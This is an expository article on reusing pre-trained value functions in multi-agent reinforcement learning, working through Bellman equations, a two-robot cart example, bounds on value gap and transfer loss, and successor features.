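# Reusing pre-trained value functions for new agents and new tasks in multi-agent reinforcement learning

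## What is a value function, and what does it mean to reuse one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several agents acting in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse, traffic lights in a city, or players in a team game. Many of its algorithms learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward will follow from a given situation. Learning a value function for a team takes a lot of trial and error, and the function fits only the team and task it was learned for.

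Transfer learning is the attempt to reuse such knowledge. *MATES* (2026), a paper on reusing single-agent policies in teams, lists value functions, policies, recorded experience and models of the environment as knowledge that can be transferred from a source task, where the learning took place, to a related target task. *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (da Silva and Costa, 2019) treats reuse in teams as a field of its own and includes transfer from one agent to another.

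### One agent

The standard model of the problem, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state s describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. When the agent takes action a in state s, it collects a reward R(s) for being in s, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Many authors let the reward depend on the action too. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state.

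Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, scales reward down once for each step of delay, so that a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on adds up to

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes two roles for the discount γ. The discount keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops at the next step, so at γ = 0.99 the agent's horizon is roughly 100 steps.

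The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. Both definitions involve an endless sum, but there is a way round it. The value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. That is the Bellman equation:

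V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the policy's choice:

V∗(s) = R(s) + γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

In a finite problem with γ below 1, V∗ is the only solution to this second equation, so solving it gives the optimal values.

For example, a robot can move a cart between a loading bay and a workshop. At each step, it either pushes the cart to the other place or waits. The reward is 1 for each step with the cart in the workshop and 0 for each step with it in the bay, and γ is 0.9. The obvious policy is to push in the bay and wait in the workshop. Under this policy, the Bellman equation for the workshop is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. For the bay, it is V = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

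In the bay, pushing has an action value of 9 and waiting has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In the workshop, waiting has an action value of 10 and pushing has 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The policy picks the action with the higher value in both places, so 9 and 10 are the optimal values. A robot that always pushes moves the cart back and forth, and solving its two value equations gives about 4.74 in the bay and 5.26 in the workshop. These values are much lower even though the task is the same, because a value depends on the policy as well as the task.

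Larger problems can rarely be solved by hand. If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the optimal Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Starting from zero in the cart example, the largest error is 10, then 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and it falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. If the probabilities are unknown, the agent learns from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. Each correction therefore depends on the agent's current estimates, so its initial values affect learning for some time. Starting from another agent's value function can therefore help or harm learning.

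An agent can act on Q by picking the highest-scoring action, but to act on V it must look one step ahead, which requires knowing where each action leads.

### Several agents

Now suppose the cart is so heavy that it moves only when two robots push together. A joint action is the combination of all agents' actions at one step. Here there are four, and only (push, push) moves the cart. If a single controller picks the joint action, the Bellman equation still holds with the joint action in place of a, and the optimal values are still 9 and 10. The problem is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly 9.8 million.

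Agents can share one reward or each receive their own. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual cooperative model, in which the whole team receives one shared reward and each agent sees only part of the state. Agents then do better if they remember what they have observed, so values are defined over histories of observations instead of states. In the more general model, the stochastic game, each agent has its own reward function. If the agents are still cooperating, their rewards can be added to give a team value, as in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026). If their interests conflict, there may be no single total worth maximising, and the most one can define for an agent is its best response to what the others do.

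Most cooperative methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, which avoids a central controller at run time. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state and every agent's observations and policy. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and notes that nobody has formally defined it. The approach has two main forms.

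In value factorisation, each agent learns its own Q, and training fits a combination of these to the joint Q. The value decomposition network (VDN) adds the agents' Qs. QMIX, a later method, passes them through a mixing network whose output cannot fall when any agent's Q rises. With either method, if each agent picks the action with its own highest Q, the resulting joint action also has the highest combined Q.

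In the other form, each agent has its own policy network, called an actor. The actors are trained with a central critic, a value network that has access to every agent's information and is used only during training.

Training a team by factorisation produces per-agent values that an agent can reuse straight away to choose actions. A central critic is mainly useful for more training, unless the new setting also allows central control.

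### Why a value function depends on the teammates

Seen from one agent's position, the other agents are part of the machinery that turns its action into a next state. Murphy writes this out. The transition probabilities that agent i faces are those of the joint task, averaged over what the others do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × (probability that the others choose a₋ᵢ in s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everybody except i and the sum runs over all their combinations. The other agents' policies sit inside the formula. If they change, agent i faces a different environment, even though the physical world is exactly as it was.

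The two robots make this concrete. Let the second robot push with probability p when the cart is in the bay, and wait when it is in the workshop. A push by the first robot now moves the cart with probability p, and its Bellman equation for the bay becomes

V(bay) = 0.9 × [p × 10 + (1 − p) × V(bay)], so V(bay) = 9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

The bay is worth 9 with a teammate that always pushes, 8.18 with one that pushes half the time, 4.74 with one that pushes a tenth of the time, and 0 with one that never pushes. The cart and the rewards are the same in all four cases.

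Per-agent values therefore become outdated when the teammates change. Zhao and Li describe them as snapshots, measured against one version of the teammates. A joint value function has the same problem. For example, the team's optimal value of 9 in the bay assumes that both robots follow the best joint policy from then on.

A new teammate may differ from the old one in its habits or its abilities. If a new robot has the same motor but different habits, the joint transition probabilities stay the same and only what each partner experiences changes. A weaker motor changes the joint probabilities too. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) represents each agent's abilities with a capability vector, a list of numbers for properties such as speed or accuracy. The task's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the vectors of the whole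 team, so a change of teammates can be treated as a change in rewards and dynamics and analyzed with the same mathematics.

### Why not simply retrain?

Mahajan and colleagues point out that even when the task stays the same, developers typically have to train agents from scratch for each team composition. The number of compositions grows very fast, and a roster of 20 different robots already allows 15,504 teams of five. If abilities vary continuously, as the maximum torque of a robot joint does, the number of possible teams is infinite. Each training run also becomes harder as the team grows, because the number of joint actions increases.

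Agents need more training when their objectives change. Zhao and Li give the example of traffic signals, which have the same junctions and phases every day but should serve different goals at rush hour and at night, and perhaps different goals on main roads and side streets at the same moment. Using a single policy for every objective takes much less training than learning a separate policy for each, but the single policy performs worse on the objectives it wasn't trained for.

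Collecting experience on the target task can also be costly, and mistakes there can do harm. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) mention driving and health care as examples in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### What can change, and what one can do about it

Three kinds of change come up again and again:

- A new reward. The world works as before, but different outcomes count. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner: one task might reward only distance covered, another might also penalise acceleration.
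- New dynamics. The same action in the same state leads somewhere else, or leads there with a different probability. The runner might face different physical rules.
- New agents. Somebody joins, leaves or gives way to a replacement. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate changes in the number and roles of agents from changes of partner. The partner problem can be severe even between equally skilled agents. Agents that learned together may have settled on an arbitrary convention, such as always going left, that an agent from another training run does not share.

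These can occur together, and there are other possibilities. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers tasks that offer different actions or represent their states differently, such as with images instead of lists of measurements. A stored value function may then not accept the new input. An extra teammate can cause the same problem because it lengthens both the state description and the joint action.

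There are also three ways to reuse a stored value function. The simplest is to act on it directly, with no training on the target task, which is zero-shot transfer in the strict sense. The second is to keep several value functions and recombine them, for instance by choosing in each state the action that scores highest under any of them. This works best if the stored values can be recalculated for the new reward. Successor features are designed to allow this, by keeping a separate running total for each component of the reward. The third is to start from the old value function and keep learning.

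In practice, methods can combine these options. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) computes values for a new game from stored ones before any learning in that game, then continues learning from those values. Comparisons between methods are fair only if each method is allowed the same amount of this extra learning. Hu and colleagues want researchers to report, for every evaluation, what changed and how much adaptation they allowed.

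### Two ways to measure the damage

How badly did a reused value function do? There are two answers, and it is easy to confuse them. Write V_S for the optimal values of the source task and V_T for those of the target task. The value gap in a state s is

|V_T(s) − V_S(s)|

and it measures how far off the stored numbers are. Now let π be the policy that was best in the source task, and V_T^π its value in the target task. The transfer loss is

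V_T(s) − V_T^π(s)

and it measures how much reward the agent gives up by following the old policy instead of the best new one. Mahajan and colleagues bound the two quantities in separate theorems. The cart shows why they need to. In the table below, every row starts from the original task, with its optimal values of 9 and 10, and reuses the original policy of pushing in the bay and waiting in the workshop. In the last two rows that policy belongs to the first of two robots, and "optimal" means the best it could do with the teammate it has.

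| Change | New optimal values (bay, workshop) | Value gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards double | 18, 20 | 9, 10 | 0, 0 |
| The bay yields the reward instead of the workshop | 10, 9 | 1, 1 | 9, 9 |
| "Push" and "wait" swap their effects | 9, 10 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |
| The teammate pushes half the time instead of always | 8.18, 10 | 0.82, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The teammate never pushes | 0, 10 | 9, 0 | 0, 0 |

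If the rewards double, every stored value is half what it should be, but the transfer loss is zero because the best actions stay the same. If the reward moves to the bay, the correct values barely change, but the policy based on the stored values fails. The transfer loss can also be zero when the robot does badly. With a teammate that never pushes, the robot collects nothing from the bay, and the loss is zero only because no other policy would collect anything either.

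When the controls are swapped, the old V is still correct in both states, but a robot that follows its old policy or old Q keeps pushing a cart that no longer moves. If the robot knows about the swap, it can use the old V to look one step ahead. Waiting in the bay now scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pushing scores 8.1, so it waits, and the loss disappears. An agent that knows the new dynamics can therefore still choose the right action from the old V, but the old Q is useless here.

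## How wrong can a reused value function be when rewards or dynamics change?

The cart is small enough that one can solve both the old task and the new one and compare the answers. With a real team nobody has the new answers, and anybody who had them would not need the old ones. What an engineer may have is a rough idea of how much the task changed, and two numbers express it. The reward gap ε_R is the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards in any state. The transition gap ε_P does the same for next-state probabilities, with the differences added up over next states:

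ε_R = max over s of |R_T(s) − R_S(s)|

ε_P = max over s and a of Σ |P_T(s′ | s, a) − P_S(s′ | s, a)|

If an action always led to one state and now leads to another 5% of the time, one probability falls by 0.05 and the other rises by 0.05, so the transition gap is 0.1. The gap reaches its maximum of 2 when an action no longer leads to any state it used to lead to.

We can derive a limit on how far off the old values can be from these two gaps, assuming that both tasks have the same states, actions and discount factor, and that no reward is negative. The same derivation applies to a centrally controlled team if a stands for the joint action. Mahajan and colleagues derive the limit for teams, then express the two gaps in terms of the agents' capability vectors.

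### From two Bellman equations to one bound

Write the optimal Bellman equation for action values once for each task:

Q_T(s, a) = R_T(s) + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s, a) V_T(s′)

Q_S(s, a) = R_S(s) + γ Σ P_S(s′ | s, a) V_S(s′)

Here V(s′) is the largest Q in state s′. Subtracting one line from the other leaves an awkward difference, because the probabilities and the values change at the same time. The way out is to add and subtract a mixed term, γ Σ P_T(s′ | s, a) V_S(s′), which combines the new probabilities with the old values. This gives

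Q_T(s, a) − Q_S(s, a) = [R_T(s) − R_S(s)] + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s, a) [V_T(s′) − V_S(s′)] + γ Σ [P_T(s′ | s, a) − P_S(s′ | s, a)] V_S(s′)

Everything so far is exact. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (Luo, Gan and Cong, 2026) gives the same identity with the signs reversed. It uses the identity to motivate an algorithm that fits Q-values to a small target dataset and penalises departures from a weighted average of source Q-values.

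Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between Q_T and Q_S over all states and actions. We consider each term on the right-hand side in turn.

The difference in rewards is at most ε_R, by definition.

The piece with V_T − V_S contributes at most γΔ. If two lists of numbers differ by at most Δ entry by entry, their largest entries also differ by at most Δ. V_T(s′) and V_S(s′) are the largest entries of two such lists, so they differ by at most Δ, and any weighted average of their differences is also at most Δ. Multiplying that average by γ gives the bound.

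The term with P_T − P_S contributes at most γ ε_P V_mid, where V_mid is half the largest source value. Subtracting V_mid from every V_S(s′) leaves the sum unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1 and their differences therefore add up to 0. The values then lie between −V_mid and V_mid instead of between 0 and 2V_mid, so the bound is half what we would get by replacing every V_S(s′) with the largest value.

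Together, Δ ≤ ε_R + γΔ + γ ε_P V_mid. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

Δ ≤ (ε_R + γ ε_P V_mid) / (1 − γ)

The value gap obeys the same limit, again because a maximum never enlarges differences. (The theorems of Mahajan and colleagues have an additional factor 1/γ, which comes from the way they pass from Q to V. This last step makes it unnecessary.)

The mixed term can instead combine the old probabilities with the new values, which makes V_mid half the largest value in the new task. Both versions are valid, so one can use whichever is smaller. The bound in *Robust Successor Features* (2026) for tasks that differ in both rewards and transitions does this by using the smaller of the two tasks' largest Q-values.

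### A machine that can break down

Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 for each step that it runs, and in the old task it never stops. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 10. In the new task, it breaks down with probability 0.05 after each step and then yields no further reward. The value of the running machine now satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V = 1/0.145, or about 6.9. The old value is therefore too high by about 3.1.

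Rewards are the same in both states, so ε_R = 0, and ε_P = 0.1. With V_mid = 5 from the old task, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 / 0.1 = 4.5. With V_mid = 3.45 from the new task, it is 3.1, which is exactly the true gap. But getting the exact answer requires the largest value in the new task, which reusing the old value function was meant to avoid computing.

The derivation loses information when it takes absolute values, because changes in rewards and dynamics can cancel. If the fragile machine's reward were 1.45 per step, its value would be 10 again and the gap would be zero, but the bound with V_mid = 5 would rise to 9.

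### Half the maximum or half the spread

Half the largest value is a safe constant to subtract when some state might have a value of zero. If the lowest value is also known, subtracting the midpoint of the two is better, and half the spread replaces V_mid in the formula. In the cart task, the values are 9 and 10, so half the spread is 0.5, compared with 5 for half the maximum.

The table shows both versions applied to the five changes to the cart. It also lists the transfer loss for comparison, and the bound on that loss comes next.

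| Change | ε_R | ε_P | Bound, half the maximum | Bound, half the spread | Largest true value gap | Largest true transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards double | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The bay yields the reward | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| "Push" and "wait" swap | 0 | 2 | 90 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The teammate pushes half the time | 0 | 1 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0 |
| The teammate never pushes | 0 | 2 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

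When computed with half the maximum value, three of the five bounds are far above 10, the highest value any state can have, so they are uninformative. Using half the spread of values instead makes all five informative, and the bound is exact for the teammate that never pushes. Changing the teammate affects the bounds only through ε_P.

### What does the old policy cost?

To bound the transfer loss, let π again be the best policy of the source task and split the loss at V_S:

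V_T(s) − V_T^π(s) = [V_T(s) − V_S(s)] + [V_S(s) − V_T^π(s)]

The difference V_T − V_S is the value gap. In V_S − V_T^π, the stored value V_S is what π earns in the source task, because π is optimal there, so this difference compares one policy in two tasks. Repeating the derivation with π's action in place of the maximum gives the same bound for it. The transfer loss is therefore at most twice the value-gap bound:

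V_T(s) − V_T^π(s) ≤ 2 (ε_R + γ ε_P V_mid) / (1 − γ)

A small example attains the factor of two in the bound. An agent presses one of two buttons at every step, with γ = 0.9. The reward depends on the button, which the derivation allows if ε_R covers every action. In the old task both buttons give a reward of 0.5, and the agent always presses the right one. In the new task the left button gives 0.55 and the right one 0.45, so ε_R = 0.05. The best policy now has a value of 5.5 and the old policy 4.5, so the loss is 1, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.05 / 0.1.

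There is an older and more general rule for agents that act on inaccurate values, which Singh and Yee published in 1994. Suppose every stored Q-value is within ε of the correct one, and the agent always takes the action with the highest score. A worse action can win only if its score is too high or the best action's score is too low, each by at most ε. One wrong choice therefore gives up at most 2ε. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted total is

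2ε / (1 − γ)

Substituting the value-gap bound for ε would give a transfer-loss bound with (1 − γ)² in the denominator. In the button task, the stored Q-values are both 5, and the correct ones are 5.5 and 5.4. The largest error is 0.5, so the general rule gives an upper bound of 10 on the loss, ten times the true loss.

The difference arises because an error of 0.5 in these Q-values already sums discrepancies of 0.05 per step over the whole future. The general rule adds that sum again at each step, which is necessary when the errors can be arbitrary. Suppose the left button pays 1 and the right one nothing, so that the correct Q-values are 10 and 9, but the agent has stored 9.5 for both. If it always breaks the tie by choosing the right button, it earns nothing and loses the full 10. These stored values do not come from a similar task, however. They are optimal only if both buttons pay 0.95,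 which differs from the right button's actual reward by 0.95. The direct bound is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it assumes that the old values were correct for a task close to the new one.

The general rule sometimes gives a better guarantee than the direct bound. If the agent knows the new rewards and dynamics and uses the old V to look one step ahead, its scores are wrong by at most γ times the value gap, so its loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the value gap. When the cart's controls swap, the value gap is zero, so this agent's loss is also zero. If the agent instead reuses the old policy blindly, the direct bound on its loss is 18 and its true loss is 9.

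Pre-trained values are also rarely exact, even for their own task. If a network's Q-values are off by up to η in the source task, the greedy policy may lose up to 2η/(1 − γ) there, and this amount adds to the transfer-loss bound. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the added loss is 20, when the best possible value is 100.

### When the guarantee is empty

The half of the argument that compares one policy in two tasks has a name of its own, the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration. Kearns and Singh needed to know how well an agent can predict a policy's value from a model that it has estimated from a limited number of visits. For rewards between 0 and 1 the usual statement is

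|V_T^π(s) − V_S^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P / (2(1 − γ)²)

This is the bound above with V_mid set to its largest possible value, 1/(2(1 − γ)). Recent papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), still use the lemma in this form.

A change with ε_R = 0.05 and ε_P = 0.1 looks modest, since rewards move by at most 5% of their range and at most 5% of the probability shifts to different next states. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, the value-gap bound is (0.05 + 0.45)/0.1 = 5. The transfer-loss bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 10. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and the two bounds are 500 and 1,000.

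If rewards are equal, the transfer-loss bound is below the largest possible value only when ε_P is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the bound therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the change in dynamics shifts no more than about 0.5% of any action's transition probability to different next states.

Part of this comes from a loose derivation. Lobel and Parr point out that the recursion lets the difference between the two tasks grow by another ε_P at every step, without limit. At ε_P = 0.1, the accumulated difference between the two state distributions may reach 2 after 20 steps. That is the largest difference possible, but the recursion still adds 0.1 at each later step.

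They count the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t is left. In the example that is 36% after 20 steps. On the overlapping part the rewards differ by at most ε_R, and on the rest they differ by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|V_T^π(s) − V_S^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

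No tighter bound exists in terms of these quantities, because the machine that breaks down attains this one. For ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.1, the formula gives 3.1, and it needs only the range of the rewards, not any values from the new task. Since the bound holds for every policy, it also limits the gap between the two tasks' optimal values. The possible breakdown can be read as a shorter horizon, since it reduces a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.855 and one of 0.99 to 0.9405.

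| ε_R = 0.05, ε_P = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Value gap, usual bound | 5 | 500 |
| Value gap, Lobel and Parr | 3.4 | 84 |
| Transfer loss, usual bound | 10 | 1,000 |
| Transfer loss, twice Lobel and Parr | 6.9 | 168 |

At γ = 0.9 the tighter formula gives a weak guarantee on the transfer loss, where the looser one gave none. At γ = 0.99 it does not help, because the loss itself can be close to the maximum. Suppose the machine has two modes. In the old task both break it with probability 0.05 per step, so either choice is equally good. In the new task one mode is safe and the other breaks it with probability 0.1. The transition gap is again 0.1. An agent that keeps using the bad mode loses 4.7 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 91 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

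The factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is also unavoidable for small gaps, because the usual lemma is the linear approximation to Lobel and Parr's formula near zero, and no other linear bound can be tighter there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that receive forecasts of upcoming transitions. A forecast error of ε causes a loss at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ)², and they construct worst cases showing that this rate cannot be improved in general.

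These worst cases depend on permanent damage. In the cart task, a wrong move does little damage because the robot can push the cart back one step later. At γ = 0.99, the cart's two states are worth 99 and 100, so half the spread is still 0.5. A transition gap of 0.1 then gives a value-gap bound of 4.95 on values of about 100. Using half the maximum instead of half the spread would give a bound of 495. How far one can trust an old value function under new dynamics therefore depends a good deal on whether the agents can recover from an unexpected transition.

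### Changes that do not matter

Adding the same constant C to every reward raises every value by C/(1 − γ), whatever the policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. With C = 1, the cart's values go from 9 and 10 to 19 and 20. The value gap is 10, exactly the bound, and the transfer loss is zero, although its bound is 20. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shift, without changing the resulting policy, to make all rewards non-negative, as its method requires.

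We can tighten the transfer-loss bound by adding a constant to the old rewards before measuring ε_R, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the new ones. This is valid because the old policy remains optimal for the shifted rewards. ε_R is then half the gap between the largest and smallest reward differences, instead of the largest absolute difference. We can also multiply the old rewards by a positive number, so ε_R is zero if every reward doubles. Neither adjustment is valid for the value gap, because shifting or scaling the rewards changes the values themselves.

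The constant must be added to the reward in every state, including the state that represents the end of the task. If an agent can end an episode and stops receiving the constant when it does, a positive constant gives it an incentive to delay ending the episode, which may change the optimal policy.

### Distances between tasks

ε_R and ε_P each record only the worst state and action. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, define a distance between two tasks for each state and action separately:

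D(s, a) = |R_T(s, a) − R_S(s, a)| + γ Σ V_S(s′) |P_T(s′ | s, a) − P_S(s′ | s, a)|

Each change in probability counts in proportion to the value of the state it concerns. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. In the global version of their result, the input is the task and the output is its optimal Q-values, which differ between two tasks by at most the largest D divided by 1 − γ. They call this property pseudo-Lipschitz because the distance is a pseudometric, which can be zero for two different tasks.

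The local version follows the differences along the paths that the agent can take. It defines d(s, a) by an equation that looks like a Bellman equation with D in the role of the reward:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s, a) × (max over a′ of d(s′, a′))

The difference between Q_T(s, a) and Q_S(s, a) is at most d(s, a). For the machine that breaks down, D is 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45 while it runs and zero afterwards. The global bound, computed from the old values, is 0.45/0.1 = 4.5. The local bound solves d = 0.45 + 0.855d, which gives d = 3.1, the true difference. The local bound is tighter because a broken machine behaves the same way in both tasks, so no further difference builds up after the breakdown.

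D's weakness is that it does not centre the values. When the cart's controls swap, D is 0.9 × (9 + 10) = 17.1 for every state and action. Both versions then give 171, whereas using half the spread gives 9.

Lecarpentier and colleagues use the local bound to speed up RMax, an algorithm that assigns the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), to any action it has not tried often enough. This makes RMax keep exploring until the data lower the estimate. The old Q-value plus d is also an upper bound on the new Q-value, and is often tighter. Their algorithm uses the lowest of RMax's bound and those from earlier tasks. If an earlier task is too different, its bound exceeds 1/(1 − γ) and has no effect, so a poor source task does not distort the agent's estimates.

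The agent does not know the new task in advance, so for unexplored actions the algorithm assumes the largest possible difference, and for explored ones it adds a margin for estimation error. The guarantee against harmful transfer then holds with high probability. The global version would be simpler to apply, but Lecarpentier and colleagues reject it for this purpose because finding the largest D can be as hard as solving both tasks.

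### Averages instead of worst cases

A large gap in one small region of the state space can make all of these bounds too loose to be useful, even if no agent ever goes there. Several papers from 2026 therefore replace the largest gap with an average over the states that a policy visits.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) prove a simulation lemma of this kind in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They weight each state by the discounted share of time the policy spends in it, and require the average reward gap and the average transition gap to be small for every action. The bound has the usual form, (ε_R + γ ε_P V_max/2)/(1 − γ), with averages in place of maxima. Suppose the transition gap is 0.1 in one room and zero elsewhere, and the policy spends 2% of its discounted time in that room. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, averaging lowers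 the bound from 4.5 to 0.09.

In return, the result holds only for one policy and only on average over its starting states. Mustakim and Lehnert acknowledge the dependence on the policy. This is often acceptable for the value of the old policy, since we know which states that policy visits. The transfer loss is harder to handle because it also depends on the best policy for the new task, which may visit different states.

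Comparing two tasks by averaging over the old policy's behaviour can miss a change that makes that policy suboptimal. For example, a robot stands in a hall where it receives a reward of 0.5 per step, with γ = 0.9. In the old task the door is locked, and the robot has learned to leave it alone. In the new task the door opens onto a room where the reward is 1 per step. Averaged over what the robot actually does, the two tasks are identical, and its policy has a value of 5 in both. But walking through the door would have a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the transfer loss is 4.5.

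Bounding the loss requires assuming that the average covers the states that better policies would visit. *Transfer from Multiple MDPs* (Lazaric and Restelli, 2011), an early analysis of transfer, makes such an assumption for an agent that learns Q-values for a target task from the pooled experience of several source tasks. The condition, known as concentrability, limits how strongly any sequence of policies can concentrate the agent on states that a reference distribution gives little weight. The limit is a constant whose square root appears in their bound. The condition fails if some policy can reach a state with zero weight.

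Their measure of the difference between tasks is also less strict than ε_P. It applies the two Bellman equations to the same candidate value function and averages the difference between the results. If a cart that used to arrive at one workshop now arrives at another of equal value, ε_P is 2, but their measure is zero. Their measure can also be small for a mixture of source tasks that are each far from the target, because the deviations may cancel out.

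Hao and colleagues (2026) rely on similar assumptions. They infer a reward from demonstrations in a source environment and use it in a target environment with different dynamics. Their error bounds require the target data to cover, up to a constant factor, the states and actions that the best policy in the target environment visits. Their preferred method, which solves for both environments jointly, also requires the source data to cover those states and actions.

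The same problem arises with learned simulators, where the simulator is the source task and reality is the target. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition. An agent trained in the simulator seeks high values, so it may find that transition and return to it repeatedly. They also consider simulators that get only the optimal value right, and call this "useful for value estimation but insufficient for policy transfer". Here the value gap is small but the transfer loss is large.

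Their remedy is to train the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. This search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the simulator's error, as measured by a second network, the critic. The guarantee still contains a coverage constant, but the algorithm keeps it down by gathering new data where the adversary finds errors. In experiments on continuous control, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for decisions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance.

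The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies policies that must keep some cost, such as damage, below a limit. It weights each difference in transition probability between the simulator and reality by the expected future cost of the state concerned, and keeps the sign. The mismatch increases the need for real data only if the simulator underestimates costs.

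Coverage is a stronger assumption for a team than for a single agent. Suppose ten agents with five actions each gather data by acting uniformly at random. In any given state, they choose each joint action with a probability of about one in 9.8 million, whereas a good joint policy may choose the same joint action every time. The coverage constant has to bound the ratio of these two probabilities, which is about 9.8 million even before counting differences in the states the team visits.

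## How can stored values be recomputed for a new reward?

A stored value combines where a policy takes the agent and what the agent earns there in one number. When the cart's reward moves from the workshop to the bay, the stored values of 9 and 10 can't be used to judge the old policy under the new reward, even though the robot moves exactly as before. Storing the movements and the rewards separately avoids this problem.

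### Successor features

Under the policy of pushing in the bay and waiting in the workshop, a robot that starts in the bay spends one step in the bay and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps in the workshop. Its record is therefore (1, 9), while the record from the workshop is (0, 10). The old rewards for the two places are (0, 1). Multiplying each record by these rewards entry by entry and adding the results (the dot product) gives the old values, 9 and 10. With the new rewards (1, 0), the same records give 1 and 0, which are the exact values of the old policy in the new task.

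Peter Dayan introduced such counts of future visits in 1993, as the successor representation. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, a short list of numbers φ that describes what happens in one step, such as picking up an object of a certain kind. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

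r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features stay the same across tasks, and the weights w define the task. Because w is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the discounted sum of rewards:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

Here ψ^π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the features when the agent takes action a and then follows π. These sums are the successor features. They obey their own Bellman equation, with features in place of rewards:

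ψ^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

Any method that learns values can therefore learn successor features, at the cost of learning one value function per feature.

If nobody supplies the new weights, the agent can estimate them by fitting observed rewards to features. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a linear regression on a set of labelled examples. This is much easier than learning values, because no example depends on other examples or on future rewards.

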